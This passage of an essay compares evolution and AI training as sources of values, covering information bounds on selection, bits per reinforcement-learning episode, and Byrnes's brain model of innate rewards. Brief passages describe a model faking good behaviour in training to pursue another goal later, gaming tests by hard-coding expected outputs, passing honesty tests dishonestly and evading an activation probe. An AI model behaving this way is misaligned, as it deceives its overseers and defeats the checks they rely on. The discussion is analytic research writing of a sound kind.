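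He then estimated how much information selection could protect against copying errors. His argument uses an old principle, "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 animals before it causes a death, so a mild mutation eventually causes as many deaths as a severe one. Maintaining any meaningful base therefore requires about the same amount of selection. Mammals miscopy about one base in 10⁸ per generation. Yudkowsky concluded that with 1 bit of selection per generation, they could maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes.

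Yudkowsky's own simulation did not support this. In it, each pair had four offspring and the fitter half of the population survived. Wei Dai, a reader who rewrote the program in C++, found that the amount of information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation in a note added to the post, but kept the general view that evolution gains information slowly.

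A wiki page on LessWrong explains the likely mistake. One mutation may cause one death, but one death can remove many mutations, because the animals that die tend to carry more than their share. Suppose G bases matter and each has a chance μ of being miscopied. A generation then adds μG errors. With random mating, the number of errors per animal varies by something of the order of √G, so removing the worse half of the population can eliminate about that many. The two balance when μG ≈ √G, or

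G ≈ 1/μ².

With μ at 10⁻⁸, this gives 10¹⁶ bases, millions of times more than the human genome has. The calculation assumes perfect selection, which real populations come nowhere near, but 25 megabytes is clearly not a mathematical upper limit.

The same square root appears in a model that the physicist David MacKay published in 1999 and that Worden wrote his 2022 paper to refute. In MacKay's model, a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. If the sites start out random, fitness has a standard deviation of √G/2. When the less fit half of the population dies, average fitness rises by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. Recombination then mixes good sites from different parents and restores much of the variation, so the next generation can make a similar gain. A genome of 10⁸ bits gains on the order of 10⁴ bits per generation this way, compared with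 about 1 bit without recombination.

Worden objects that MacKay counts the wrong thing and assumes an unrealistic kind of fitness. Worden's measure counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. By this measure, a species that goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue gains 1 bit. He also argues that fitness is at least multiplicative rather than additive, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes, and a complex organ may fail if one part is wrong.

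But the old limit doesn't hold just because fitness effects multiply. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated 1,000 sites whose effects on fitness multiply. Selection affected each site only weakly, so each held just 0.088 bits, but together they held 88 bits in a population of only 40. Worden's point is more convincing for parts that are useless until all of them are in place, since selection can't favour the first few steps.

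Hledík and colleagues also prove a more general bound. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different populations away from what mutation and chance alone would produce. If selection fixes particular letters at n sites, that counts as 2n bits, while letters that would probably come out differently in a rerun of evolution count for nothing. The gain in one generation satisfies

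ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩.

D is the accumulated information in bits and N is the population size. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection affects the choice of both parents. C, also in bits, measures how unequally individuals reproduce, and ⟨C⟩ is its expected value. If one individual in eight reproduces, and those that do are equally successful, C is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same figure as at the start of this calculation. The new bound is therefore the old figure multiplied by the number of parents.

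A population gets close to this larger figure only when selection on each site is weak. If selection is so strong that a new variant takes over in one generation, the population gains only 1 bit per unit of C, whatever its size. Hledík and colleagues say this is why earlier derivations, including Worden's, arrived at much stricter limits.

Their example assumes an effective population of 10,000, sexual reproduction and C = 0.03, which allows 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would come to 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the most the human genome could hold. They think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

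Whether selection can add 1 bit or 600 bits per generation affects how much it could have changed human values. Worden concludes that the last 2 million years can have added very little to the design of the human brain compared with what it shares with other mammals. At 20 years per generation, that period allows about 12 kilobytes at 1 bit per generation and 7.5 megabytes at 600. At the lower rate, any specifically human drives would have to be small adjustments to older ones. The higher rate leaves much more room, but it is an upper bound, not an estimate of what selection achieved.

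### Bits per token and bits per episode

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and is then trained on the actual one. If it assigned that token probability p, the token carries −log₂ p bits of information. A token assigned a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits. One assigned 99 per cent carries about 0.01 bits, so the model has almost nothing to learn from it.

These bits measure surprise, and only some of them relate to values. In the sentence "She told her boss the truth, and he thanked her", the word "thanked" gives the model a little information about how people respond to honesty. If the sentence named the boss, the name might account for more bits without giving the model any such information.

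Reinforcement learning supplies much less per attempt. Suppose a model tries a programming task, the grader returns only pass or fail, and the model passes with probability p. On average the result carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass-or-fail grade provides at most 1 bit of information on average, when passing and failing are equally likely. At a 10 per cent success rate, a pass provides 3.3 bits and a failure 0.15, but passes are rare, so the average is 0.47. At 1 per cent, the average drops to 0.08. A finer grade can provide more, up to about 3.5 bits for a whole number from 0 to 10.

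If the success rate is 10 per cent, a single pass-or-fail grade on a 5,000-token answer supplies 0.47 bits. Pretraining on 5,000 tokens at an average of 3 bits each would supply up to 15,000 bits, about 30,000 times as many.

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO make all the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. In GRPO the expectation comes from the other answers in the group, so a group in which every answer fails provides no signal. With eight answers per group and a 10 per cent success rate, this happens in 43 per cent of groups.

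Networks can store far more than this. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per weight. At that rate, a million weights could hold the results of more than 8 million attempts at 0.47 bits each. The paper cites an argument by Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab that reinforcement learning provides only a few bits per episode, so a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model) has enough room for that information. But the paper also notes that nobody has measured in bits whether reinforcement learning adds information to a model or mainly changes how often it does things it could already do.

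If reinforcement learning mostly selects among characters that a pretrained model can already play, a small number of bits could have a large effect on the model's values. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 such characters, though bits that come from rewards can't distinguish two characters that would have earned the same rewards.

| Step | Most it can add | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One generation, Worden | log₂(N/2) bits, so 1 bit for 4 offspring per pair and 3 bits for 16 | Long-run average; counts only what shows in bodies and behaviour |
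| One generation, MacKay's model | Of the order of √G, or 10⁴ bits for a genome of 10⁸ | Recombination; effects on fitness add up |
| One generation, Hledík and colleagues | kN⟨C⟩, or 600 bits in their example | Approachable only when selection on each site is weak |
| One pass-or-fail episode | 1 bit, or 0.47 at 10 per cent success | One result for the whole attempt |
| One predicted token | 3 bits at probability 1/8 | Measures surprise, whatever the subject |

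### Why selection did not make people want genetic fitness

A faster rate would not have made people care about inclusive genetic fitness. Selection can only favour variants that exist, so some ancestors would have needed to have that desire, or at least the beginnings of it, and to leave more offspring as a result. But the biologist W. D. Hamilton didn't set out the concept until 1964, so nobody before then could have wanted inclusive fitness as such. Hunger, lust, jealousy and attachment to children did vary, so selection could adjust those.

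Such a desire would have needed an inborn model of DNA, which could hardly have evolved step by step either, because a partial model would not have helped anyone have more children.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the difference by how information about a training objective gets into a model. Some comes through the adjustments that training makes, and some through the data the model takes in. For human ancestors the first route was narrow, because all information about fitness had to pass through differences in reproduction and into the genome. They didn't have the second route, whereas a language model can even read about its own training in ordinary text.

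A model can understand an objective without having it as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a model that understands what its training rewards but has a different goal. Such a model might behave well during training only because it predicts that this will help it achieve that goal later.

The missing concept doesn't explain everything Yudkowsky points to, either. Our ancestors may have had no idea of inclusive fitness, but they knew what a surviving child was. A strong desire for as many surviving children as possible would have served fitness better than lust does, especially once people had contraception. Selection instead produced a mixture of drives that had led to enough children in the past. One could reply that people have to learn what a surviving child is, and that the genome had no easy way to attach a desire to a learned idea. Even so, a process that selects by results can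 leave a mind with any motive that used to produce those results, including one that stops producing them when circumstances change.

Training a language model carries the same risk, even though a pretrained model already understands the concepts involved. Suppose raters reward honest answers but never catch a certain kind of clever falsehood. "Be honest" and "say what the rater will believe" then earn equal reward. The gradient can adjust 70 billion weights separately, but the rewards provide no basis for strengthening one rule over the other.

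### Developers as the outer loop

The Countdown experiments include a small example of developers selecting training recipes by their results. Qiu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning was sensitive to the learning rate and to a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For each model, they tried a small grid of values for these settings and kept the combination that performed best.

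Choosing the best of 16 recipes supplies at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits about which recipe to use, not much more than a generation in which 2 of 16 offspring survive. Hledík and colleagues note that the burden of artificial selection can also be measured by the number of candidates someone has to raise or test, and that very strong selection brings quick gains but uses up the variety that later gains depend on. AI developers face the same problems. Large training runs are expensive, and a company that builds everything on one recipe that did well early has fewer alternatives if that recipe has a hidden flaw.

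Unlike natural selection, developers also have a concept of what they are selecting for. A company can describe honesty and write training examples of it. This provides far more information than the 4 bits from picking a winner, and it removes the particular obstacle that kept fitness out of human desires.

The main limit is then what the tests can detect. Suppose a company fine-tunes 100 versions of an assistant, 20 of them honest. All 20 pass its test, but so do one in eight of the others, leaving 30 versions, 10 of them dishonest. A pass provides 3 bits of evidence for honesty. If those 10 pass because they have learned what the test measures, rerunning it won't remove them. The company needs another kind of evidence, such as whether the model's internal activations indicate that it believes what it is saying.

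## How can a small genome produce specific desires, and what plays that part in AI training?

Selection didn't make people want genetic fitness, but it did make nearly all of them care what others think of them. This is puzzling because social standing, like genetic fitness, is an abstract idea, and every child has to learn it. Sutskever raised the problem in his November 2025 interview with Patel. He finds a desire for good-smelling food easy to explain, because the genome can wire the sense of smell to the brain's reward system. But no sense organ detects social standing, so the brain has to infer it from many pieces of information. Sutskever knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution made people desire it.

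Sutskever suggested, then rejected, the idea that the genome makes activity at certain brain locations rewarding, whatever the neurons there come to represent. This would fit the fact that brain regions sit in roughly the same place in most people, but when surgeons remove half of a young child's brain, the usual regions all end up in the remaining half. He added that people with all kinds of mental conditions still tend to care about their social standing, so the real mechanism must be robust.

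### Why genes can't point to a learned concept

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the genome has no direct way to specify desires or fears about most concepts. To build in a fear of death directly, for example, the genome would have to specify a circuit that becomes active only when a person thinks about death. But a person's idea of death is a pattern among neurons that forms through learning. The pattern differs between people, and small children don't have it at all, so genes that lay down the circuit before birth have nothing to connect it to.

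Turner compares this with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training starts, the engineer would need to write a program that reads the network's internal state and counts the trees it represents, without knowing which weights will encode trees or how. Sensory input avoids this difficulty because the cells that carry signals out of the retina are in a predictable place. Genes could wire a rough detector for cute faces to those cells and let it trigger a reward, but they could not do the same for thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or somebody of higher status.

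Turner accepts that evolution might have found a workaround, but he put the chance that the genome can access several such mental events at under 4 per cent. He raised this to 8 per cent after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo and later lowered it to 3 per cent. He reached these figures by judgement rather than calculation.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks the argument proves too much, because the genome has no access to a finished heart or spine either. Variants that happen to build a better one spread anyway, and he sees no reason why desires should be different. Pope, defending Turner, replied that the argument is about what a fixed circuit can connect to, not how selection finds designs. That seems right, because chemical signals in the embryo guide heart cells to their places, but which neurons represent death depends on what a person has learned.

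The argument leaves indirect routes open. Animals regulated hunger and temperature and responded to danger long before they had anything like a cortex, and some of Turner's critics suggest that evolution connected the newer learning machinery to these older control systems. A desire could then depend on a bodily signal that already reflects a lot of processing. This would give genes access to much more than signals from the eyes and nose, though still not to social standing.

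If Turner is right, adult values come from fairly simple innate machinery and a lot of learning. This would be encouraging for alignment, because it would mean that at least one process can make a learner care about things nobody could have specified in advance. We still need to explain how the learned concepts become connected to the innate reactions.

### From a flinch to the word "spider"

The answer Byrnes proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) relies on his division of the brain into a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and a learning subsystem that includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala. The brainstem has its own small visual system, the superior colliculus, which responds to simple patterns of shape and motion. That is enough to trigger a flinch at a skittering spider, along with a burst of physiological arousal and a negative reward.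 The detector is crude, so it also reacts to centipedes and harmless spiders, and it can miss a venomous spider that sits still.

The second part is a learned predictor, probably in or near the amygdala. Its input is activity in the cortex, where the person's concepts are. The innate reaction serves as its label, much as a human label does in supervised machine learning. A simple version of such a predictor would adjust its connections by

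Δw = η · a · (y − p) · x.

The vector x records which cortical concepts are active, w gives the strength of each concept's connection to the predictor, and p = w · x is the prediction. The label y is 1 if the innate detector fires and 0 if it doesn't, and η is the learning rate. The factor a is 1 when the person is attending to what is in front of him and 0 when he is daydreaming.

Suppose η is 0.5 and only the concept "spider" is active. Three encounters raise its connection from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Later a friend says, "There's a spider on your back." The brainstem detects nothing, but the words activate the concept and the predictor outputs 0.875. In Byrnes's account, this output can itself trigger the innate reaction, so the man shudders.

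In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone explained to Patel why the reaction to spiders spreads so far. The innate detector uses input from the superior colliculus and a few other sensors, but the predictor uses a whole model of the world, where a book about spiders or a room known for them activates some of the same neurons as a spider does.

Attention matters because a predictor that learned from everything in the cortex would learn the wrong associations. If a man is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, he shouldn't learn to flinch at Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the detector also triggers an orienting reflex, which turns the man's eyes towards the spider and involuntarily draws his thoughts to it before the predictor updates.

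In an exchange that Byrnes copied into the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, someone objected that this isn't selective enough, because the man should also become afraid of the dark corner, the person beside him and the fabric he is wearing. Byrnes replied that attention moves about ten times a second, so fewer things are active together than the objector assumed.

Later experience could also do some of the sorting. Under the simple rule above, a first spider in a dark corner raises the connections of both "spider" and "corner" to 0.5. Two visits to the corner without a spider then lower the "corner" connection to 0.125, and another spider somewhere else raises the "spider" connection to 0.75. If a man avoids the corner after the first spider, the "corner" connection stays at 0.5.

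The genome would have to specify the detector, the flinch, the orienting reflex, whether the experience counts as good or bad, and the predictor's learning rule and connections. Everything else, including the concept of a spider, is learned. Most of this machinery can be reused. Marblestone writes in the magazine Asterisk that there may be hundreds or thousands of such predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, each trained on a different innate signal. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing an adult's likes and desires would take millions or billions. At 40 characters a line, 5,000 lines would take up 200 kilobytes, which fits easily in a genome.

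Marblestone describes a similar scheme from cognitive science, a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman. The model's only innate cue for finding hands is the sight of one thing making another move, and it labels whatever caused the motion as a hand. If it also has an innate face detector, it can then learn where people are looking, on the assumption that eyes tend to follow hands. So one crude cue can provide the labels for learning a richer concept, which then provides the labels for learning the next.

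### From eye contact to social standing

Approval is harder for a genome to specify than a spider, because it has no shape or typical way of moving. Byrnes starts from innate detectors that respond to other people's faces, voices, gait and eye contact. He thinks they all switch on a common signal that another human is present or in mind. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings, so any feeling represented in the cortex is likely to be one that fits the other person.

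Suppose Ahmed sees Zoe smile. The idea of pleasure becomes active in his cortex, and a predictor trained on his own past pleasures responds to it. Because the signal for another human is on, the steering subsystem treats the response as Zoe's pleasure. In simplified form, the reward Ahmed then feels is

R = F · S · P.

P is how pleased the other person seems, with negative values for displeasure. F runs from positive for a friend to negative for an enemy, and S is how much seems to be at stake. A friend's pleasure is therefore rewarding, which produces compassion, while an enemy's pleasure is unpleasant, which produces spite. A boss's mood matters more than a neighbour's because S is larger for the boss.

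Byrnes thinks the circuit produces a desire to be liked, although nothing in it refers to being liked. It responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact with Ahmed, turns to face him or calls his name. The other person is thinking about Ahmed at those moments, so the pleasure he detects is very often pleasure about him. Over the years, the predictors extend the reward to absent people, strangers and a reputation on an internet forum. Byrnes says a man who dreams of becoming a film star needn't have any concept of status, even though everyone around him would call his dream status-seeking.

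If this is correct, it answers Sutskever without requiring a gene for social standing. It also explains why selection could produce this desire more easily than a desire for genetic fitness. The method works because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share the concept of happiness, which the steering subsystem can attach to a feeling of its own. Byrnes notes that the method doesn't work for arbitrary concepts, and gives inclusive fitness as one example.

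The evidence gets weaker with each step. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes considers the two subsystems, the innate detectors, and the predictors rock-solid. He feels pretty good about the part on attention and empathy, but describes the particular social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best. He cites an experiment in which rats free a trapped companion, but only one they feel friendly towards. That fits a compassion circuit, though he concedes that rats might just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he adds that, as far as he knows, scientists haven't yet identified the neurons for "friend" and "enemy".

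A reader there pointed out that a desire for approval can explain why people follow norms, but not how they began punishing strangers for dishonesty, since this earns approval only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign of caring about honesty. Byrnes answered with the example of two sisters who have to agree on a dinner. One wants pizza and the other sushi, so each makes the other's evening worse, and each starts to treat the other a little like an enemy. Once people have seen this often enough, they take anger at a behaviour as evidence that someone disapproves of it, and can show anger to win approval from others who disapprove. The reply is plausible, but the theory's ability to accommodate new cases so easily is also a reason for caution. Marblestone, who admires the theory, says that it isn't fully worked out in biological or algorithmic terms, and that testing it without a better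 map of the brain would be somewhat like searching without knowing where to look.

### What the cell types show

Marblestone's main anatomical evidence comes from atlases that sort brain cells by the genes they use. He told Patel that neurons need some way to recognise each other if they are to connect without learning. Most likely, each type carries its own receptors and surface proteins, and a synapse forms when the right pair meet. A brain with many innate circuits should therefore contain many types of neuron, whereas a learning network can repeat a few types, much as an eight-layer network takes hardly more code than a three-layer one.

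The atlases fit this prediction. Marblestone cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. In another mouse brain atlas published that year, Zizhen Yao and colleagues at the Allen Institute divided the cells into 5,322 clusters and also found more neuron types in the lower parts of the brain than in the upper parts, which include the cortex. But the types in the lower parts were closely related, while those in the upper parts differed more from one another. In a 2023 atlas of the human brain, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues divided the cells into 3,313 groups at the finest level.

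Counting cell types doesn't tell us much about what the cells do. The brainstem also controls breathing, heart rate and swallowing, which would need special wiring even in an animal with no social life. The number of clusters also depends on how finely the researchers divide the data. Marblestone himself says that nobody knows how most of these cells connect or what their circuits mean. Byrnes agrees that genes set the large-scale wiring of the cortex and leave the detailed patterns to learning. The counts therefore support the claim that much innate detail lies outside the cortex, but they aren't evidence for a spider predictor or a compassion circuit in particular.

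Other animals provide more direct evidence about how rewards work. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to its own compartment of the region where the fly learns associations. Marblestone points out in Asterisk that this looks like an old design for training many predictors at once. Young songbirds listen to an older bird, remember its song and then practise thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to the remembered song or further from it, and this error signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. The genome can't contain the particular song a young bird hears, so this innate reward must depend on something learned.

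### Are values heritable?

Miller's main objection comes from twin studies. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in some population that goes with genetic differences. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people, so a simple estimate is

h² = 2(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. If scores on a political questionnaire correlate at 0.55 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal ones, heritability is 0.4.

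Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49 and, for most traits, little effect from the home that twins share. He puts heritability at about 40 per cent for political values and for the five main personality traits, and also lists religiosity, attitudes to dishonesty and vegetarianism as heritable. Heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it goes from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller thinks these findings contradict shard theory, which Turner and Pope developed from the inaccessibility argument. Shard theory holds that values grow out of crude innate rewards. If genes only set up a few rewards before birth, Miller argues, their influence should fade as experience accumulates.

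Byrnes accepts the twin studies and sees no contradiction. People may inherit different reward circuits and then gravitate towards the ideas and ways of life that suit them. A girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing can't become an authoritarian until she encounters the arguments, which may not happen until adulthood. Her genes therefore influence her politics more as she gets older. Byrnes says he doesn't know what kind of reward would make such politics appealing. Some innate rewards also change with physical development, as sex drive does at puberty.

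Miller's own list supports this reply. It includes voter turnout and entrepreneurship, and nobody thinks the genome contains the concept of a ballot or a business loan. Genes can influence how people respond to such things through boldness, sociability or sensitivity to disapproval. Conversely, a trait can be entirely innate and have almost no heritability. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, and most variation in leg number comes from accidents.

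Changing a single setting might be enough to make someone nearly indifferent to other people's feelings. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes speculates that some people with a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder have constitutionally low arousal. In his circuit, this would make S small in every encounter, so other people's pleasure and pain would have little effect on them, even though their concepts of pleasure and pain were normal.

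Twin studies therefore can't settle whether Turner is right. Pope guesses that genes account for about half of the variation in values and says that shard theory predicts no particular figure. The studies count against the idea that upbringing alone determines values, since children with different genes raised in the same home often grow up to want different things. They may also understate the influence of culture, because they usually compare people within a single culture.

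### Searching for a reward function

Survival and reproduction would make poor rewards because an animal that learned only from its own death or failure to mate would learn too late. Evolution instead supplied intermediate rewards for things like warmth, food and play. Simulations suggest that selection by results can find such rewards. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures with two inherited networks. One rated the creature's situation, and the other chose actions and learned from those ratings. The rating network stayed fixed during a creature's life and changed only through selection across generations. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longer than populations with either alone.

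In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto tested a large set of reward functions on an agent in a small grid with two boxes, measuring its fitness by how often it ate. In one version, the boxes contained food only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward functions gave the agent reward for opening boxes even when they were empty, so an observer who didn't know that food would come later might conclude that the agent just liked opening boxes. This reward led the agent to master the skill before food appeared.

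These simulations support the idea that a useful reward can differ from the goal behind it, but Sutskever's problem doesn't arise in them. The researchers defined in advance what counted as food or an open box, so the reward never had to be linked to a concept that the agent had learned.

Language models have since made such a search better informed. In 2023 researchers at Nvidia and several universities built Eureka, which prompts GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots, trains a robot with each, and then prompts it to improve the best ones. Across 29 environments, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks.

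### Rewards in post-training

Developers now use roughly three kinds of reward after pretraining, and they resemble different parts of Byrnes's scheme.

Rewards for checkable tasks are the closest to innate detectors. A short program runs tests on the model's code or compares its answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Like the spider detector, this program is small, fixed and easy to fool. A model can get the full reward by writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. The program also cannot detect whether an answer is tactful or honest, just as the superior colliculus cannot detect that a spider is harmless.

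A reward model is more like the learned predictor. It generalises from labels to cases that nobody has labelled, only here the labels come from human raters instead of a flinch. Developers usually train it so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the scores it gives the two answers. A gap of 1 means that it expects raters to choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88 per cent.

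The brain's predictor and the reward model differ in two ways that matter for values. First, innate detectors go on correcting a person's predictors for life, by firing or failing to fire. If a developer stops collecting labels but keeps training the main model, the reward model goes uncorrected just as the answers start to differ from those the raters saw. Second, a reward model normally starts from a pretrained language model, so unlike an innate detector, it can already represent honesty and tact before it is trained on any labels.

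With the third kind of reward, a developer can name a concept directly. A language model grades an answer by how well it follows written principles, such as an instruction not to flatter the user. Anthropic published an early version of this method in 2022 as constitutional AI. Turner's engineer couldn't find the concept of a tree inside an untrained network, but a developer today can write the word "tree" and expect the grading model to apply the concept. The steering subsystem has no equivalent. The closest human counterpart is a parent who explains what a child did wrong, but the parent still relies on the child's innate rewards to make the explanation matter.

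| Signal | Human concepts it starts with | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable task reward | None, beyond what the programmer wrote into the check | Innate detector, as for sweetness or a skittering shape |
| Reward model | Those of the pretrained model it starts from | Learned predictor, with raters in place of the flinch |
| Model grader with written principles | Those of the grader, which a developer can name in words | A parent or teacher, outside the brain |

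Still, the grader's concept of honesty is in the grader, not in the model being trained. The grader judges the model's answer, and sometimes its written reasoning, so like a human rater it can't distinguish two motives that produce the same text. Part of Turner's problem has become easier, since developers can now say what they want to reward, but they still can't be sure which motive the reward strengthens.

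The brain may have one advantage over a grader that receives only finished text, because Byrnes's predictors read activity in the cortex directly, so a thought alone can set off an innate reaction. A man can feel ashamed of a lie while he is still planning it. The grader has no access to a model's internal activity, however well it understands lying. Developers could imitate the brain by training a small classifier, or probe, on a model's internal activations, with labels from people or a trusted grader. But if they use the probe's output as a reward, the model may learn to represent its plans in ways that the probe misses.

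The human system has a similar weakness, because its innate signals respond to apparent approval even when it is insincere. Byrnes mentions that people might become addicted to sycophantic digital friends, whose praise could satisfy the desire to be liked without anyone liking them. More generally, Marblestone cautions in Asterisk that Byrnes's account of the brain may have little relevance to AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, without continuous learning or a separate world model.

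## Does a lifetime of experience correspond to training data?

Innate drives and rewards can't do much until a brain has experience for them to act on. Over two decades, a child takes in sights, speech and other people's reactions, and develops a detailed model of the world, along with loyalties and scruples that no gene describes. Pretraining looks broadly similar, because in both cases a general learner gets most of the detail from its input. A network learns concepts such as debt, tact and betrayal from an enormous amount of text, without its developer ever writing them down.

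The comparison also helps explain why people seem to learn so quickly. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving cars on billions of miles. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the teenager has already had nearly two decades of pretraining. It cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, in which people finished a simple platform game in under two minutes but needed more than twenty minutes when the researchers disguised its objects.

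Byrnes objected in the comments that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could train for 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. So even if experience corresponds to training data, the learning algorithms may differ a good deal.

### How much does a person take in?

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate how fast information passes through a person by counting the actions he could have chosen. A skilled typist produces two words a second at five characters each, and English carries about 1 bit per character because it is so predictable, so

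2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

People who memorise packs of cards or solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded process information within a factor of two of this rate. The senses transmit far more. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, so 6 million of them can transmit roughly 1.6 gigabits a second.

At 10 bits a second, 30 years of 16-hour waking days add up to about 6.3 billion bits, or 790 megabytes, which is coincidentally almost exactly the size of the genome. At a gigabit a second, the total would be 79 petabytes, a hundred million times as much.

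Which figure to use depends on whether people learn much that they never consciously notice. The New York Times (2024) quoted the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, who said the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. Zheng and Meister's reply to the general objection relies on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. They saw edges within about 40 degrees of angle instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. But even a perfect adjustment would have taken only

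log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits.

That number is a conditional description length, though. Two bits are enough because the kitten's brain already has cells that respond to edges at particular angles. Learning to recognise a mother's face or an angry tone of voice could take far more bits.

Estimates of visual input vary too. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through sight as there are in all the text on the internet. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the optic nerve has carried 300 terabytes by the age of 12, counted after the retina compresses the image. It calculates that this is about 15 times the information in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens.

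But Byrnes and Patel both point out that people who are blind from birth, or both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't need the missing sense. These people also show no obvious sign of caring less about fairness or friendship. So those values can't require most of the 300 terabytes of experience.

For language alone, though, models get far more data than people do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), from a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, puts a child's exposure at less than 100 million words by age 13. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) puts the total at about 200 million by adulthood. Open models now train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. A person hearing 30,000 words a day would need about 820,000 years to hear the 9 trillion tokens used to train one small Llama model, according to *Large Language Models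 as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025).

Words and tokens aren't quite the same unit. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts a person's exposure at 350 million words by college age, but warns that people meet each word in a rich setting while a model gets only the text. A toddler who hears "hot" as her father pulls her hand from the stove learns about the stove as well as the word.

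| Quantity | Size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years at 10 bits a second | 0.8 gigabytes | Unconscious learning, and how much the person forgets |
| Output of the retinas to age 12 | 300 terabytes | How much of it is repetition |
| Language to adulthood | 200 million words | What the setting adds to each word |
| Large open corpus | 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes | How much the weights keep |

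None of these figures measures what the learner retains. A memory champion can take in a shuffled pack at 18 bits a second and may have forgotten the order a week later. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 can store about 0.07 bits per token of its training data, so it can't have kept most of the text word for word. The amount retained is also a poor guide to the effect on values. A boy can become afraid of dogs for life after one bite, yet form no strong preference from years of traffic noise.

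Even a single word of experience doesn't have a fixed value. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model to parents' reports on 1,841 children. In it, the odds that a child says a given word grow as

odds ∝ t^κ,

where t is the child's age. If every month of speech counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling the age would double the odds. Frank's estimates of κ run from 10.6 to 13.3, which means that doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than a thousand. When he trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, their κ stayed close to 1. Parents' reports also reflect how well a child can speak, so some of the acceleration may have nothing to do with learning from words. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that children use what they already know, and a maturing brain, to get more from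 each new sentence.

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) lists three possible reasons why children need so much less language than large language models do: concepts they already have, input from several senses, and conversation with people who respond to them. The last may matter most for values, since seeing a friend's reaction to being lied to teaches a child something different from a story about lying.

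### Choice, reward and continued learning

People choose much of their experience. A boy who enjoys applause joins a drama club, gets more applause and comes to care about it more, so his values help select the experience that later shapes them. A network in pretraining has no such influence, because its predictions for one document don't change which document comes next. The loop appears only in reinforcement learning, where the model's own answers become its training data. If a model often flatters users, raters see more flattery that they can reward.

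Innate rewards steer this choice from the start. Curiosity is the clearest example, and it also works in machines. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes game-playing agents that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. They beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in an Atari set, including some in which ordinary reinforcement learning agents rarely find a reward.

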